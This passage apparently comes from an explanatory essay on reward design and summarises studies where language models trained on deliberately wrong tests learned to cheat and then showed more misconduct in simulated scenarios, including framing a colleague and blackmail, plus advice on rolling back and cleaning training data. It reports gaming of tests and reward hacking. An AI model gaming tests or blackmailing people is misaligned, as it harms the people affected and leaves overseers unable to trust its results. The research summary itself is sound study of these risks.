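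Some researchers suspect that learning to cheat has a more serious effect, making a model behave badly in general. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating. They measured misconduct in simulated situations, including one where the model could frame a colleague and another where it could blackmail someone. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated but showed about as little misconduct as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

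This replicated an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, so the effect is probably real under these conditions. But the prompt gave hints about how to cheat, and each condition had only about five runs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found no such effect on its main measure, on which models trained to exploit rewards scored 0% for misaligned answers. However, an internal feature linked to toxic behaviour became more active, which may be an early sign of the same effect.

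None of these experiments tested the milder exploits typical of partial credit, such as padding or blanket hedging. The effect of the prompt suggests that it matters whether the model treats an exploit as forbidden. If so, learning to pad answers may lead to less harmful behavior elsewhere than learning to sabotage a test, though this is a guess.

Even so, correcting the reward may not remove a habit the policy has already learned. It is safer to go back to a version of the model from before the exploit appeared, fix the reward and resume training from there. The designer should also keep the affected responses out of later training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which never had the "Nerdy" personality but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.
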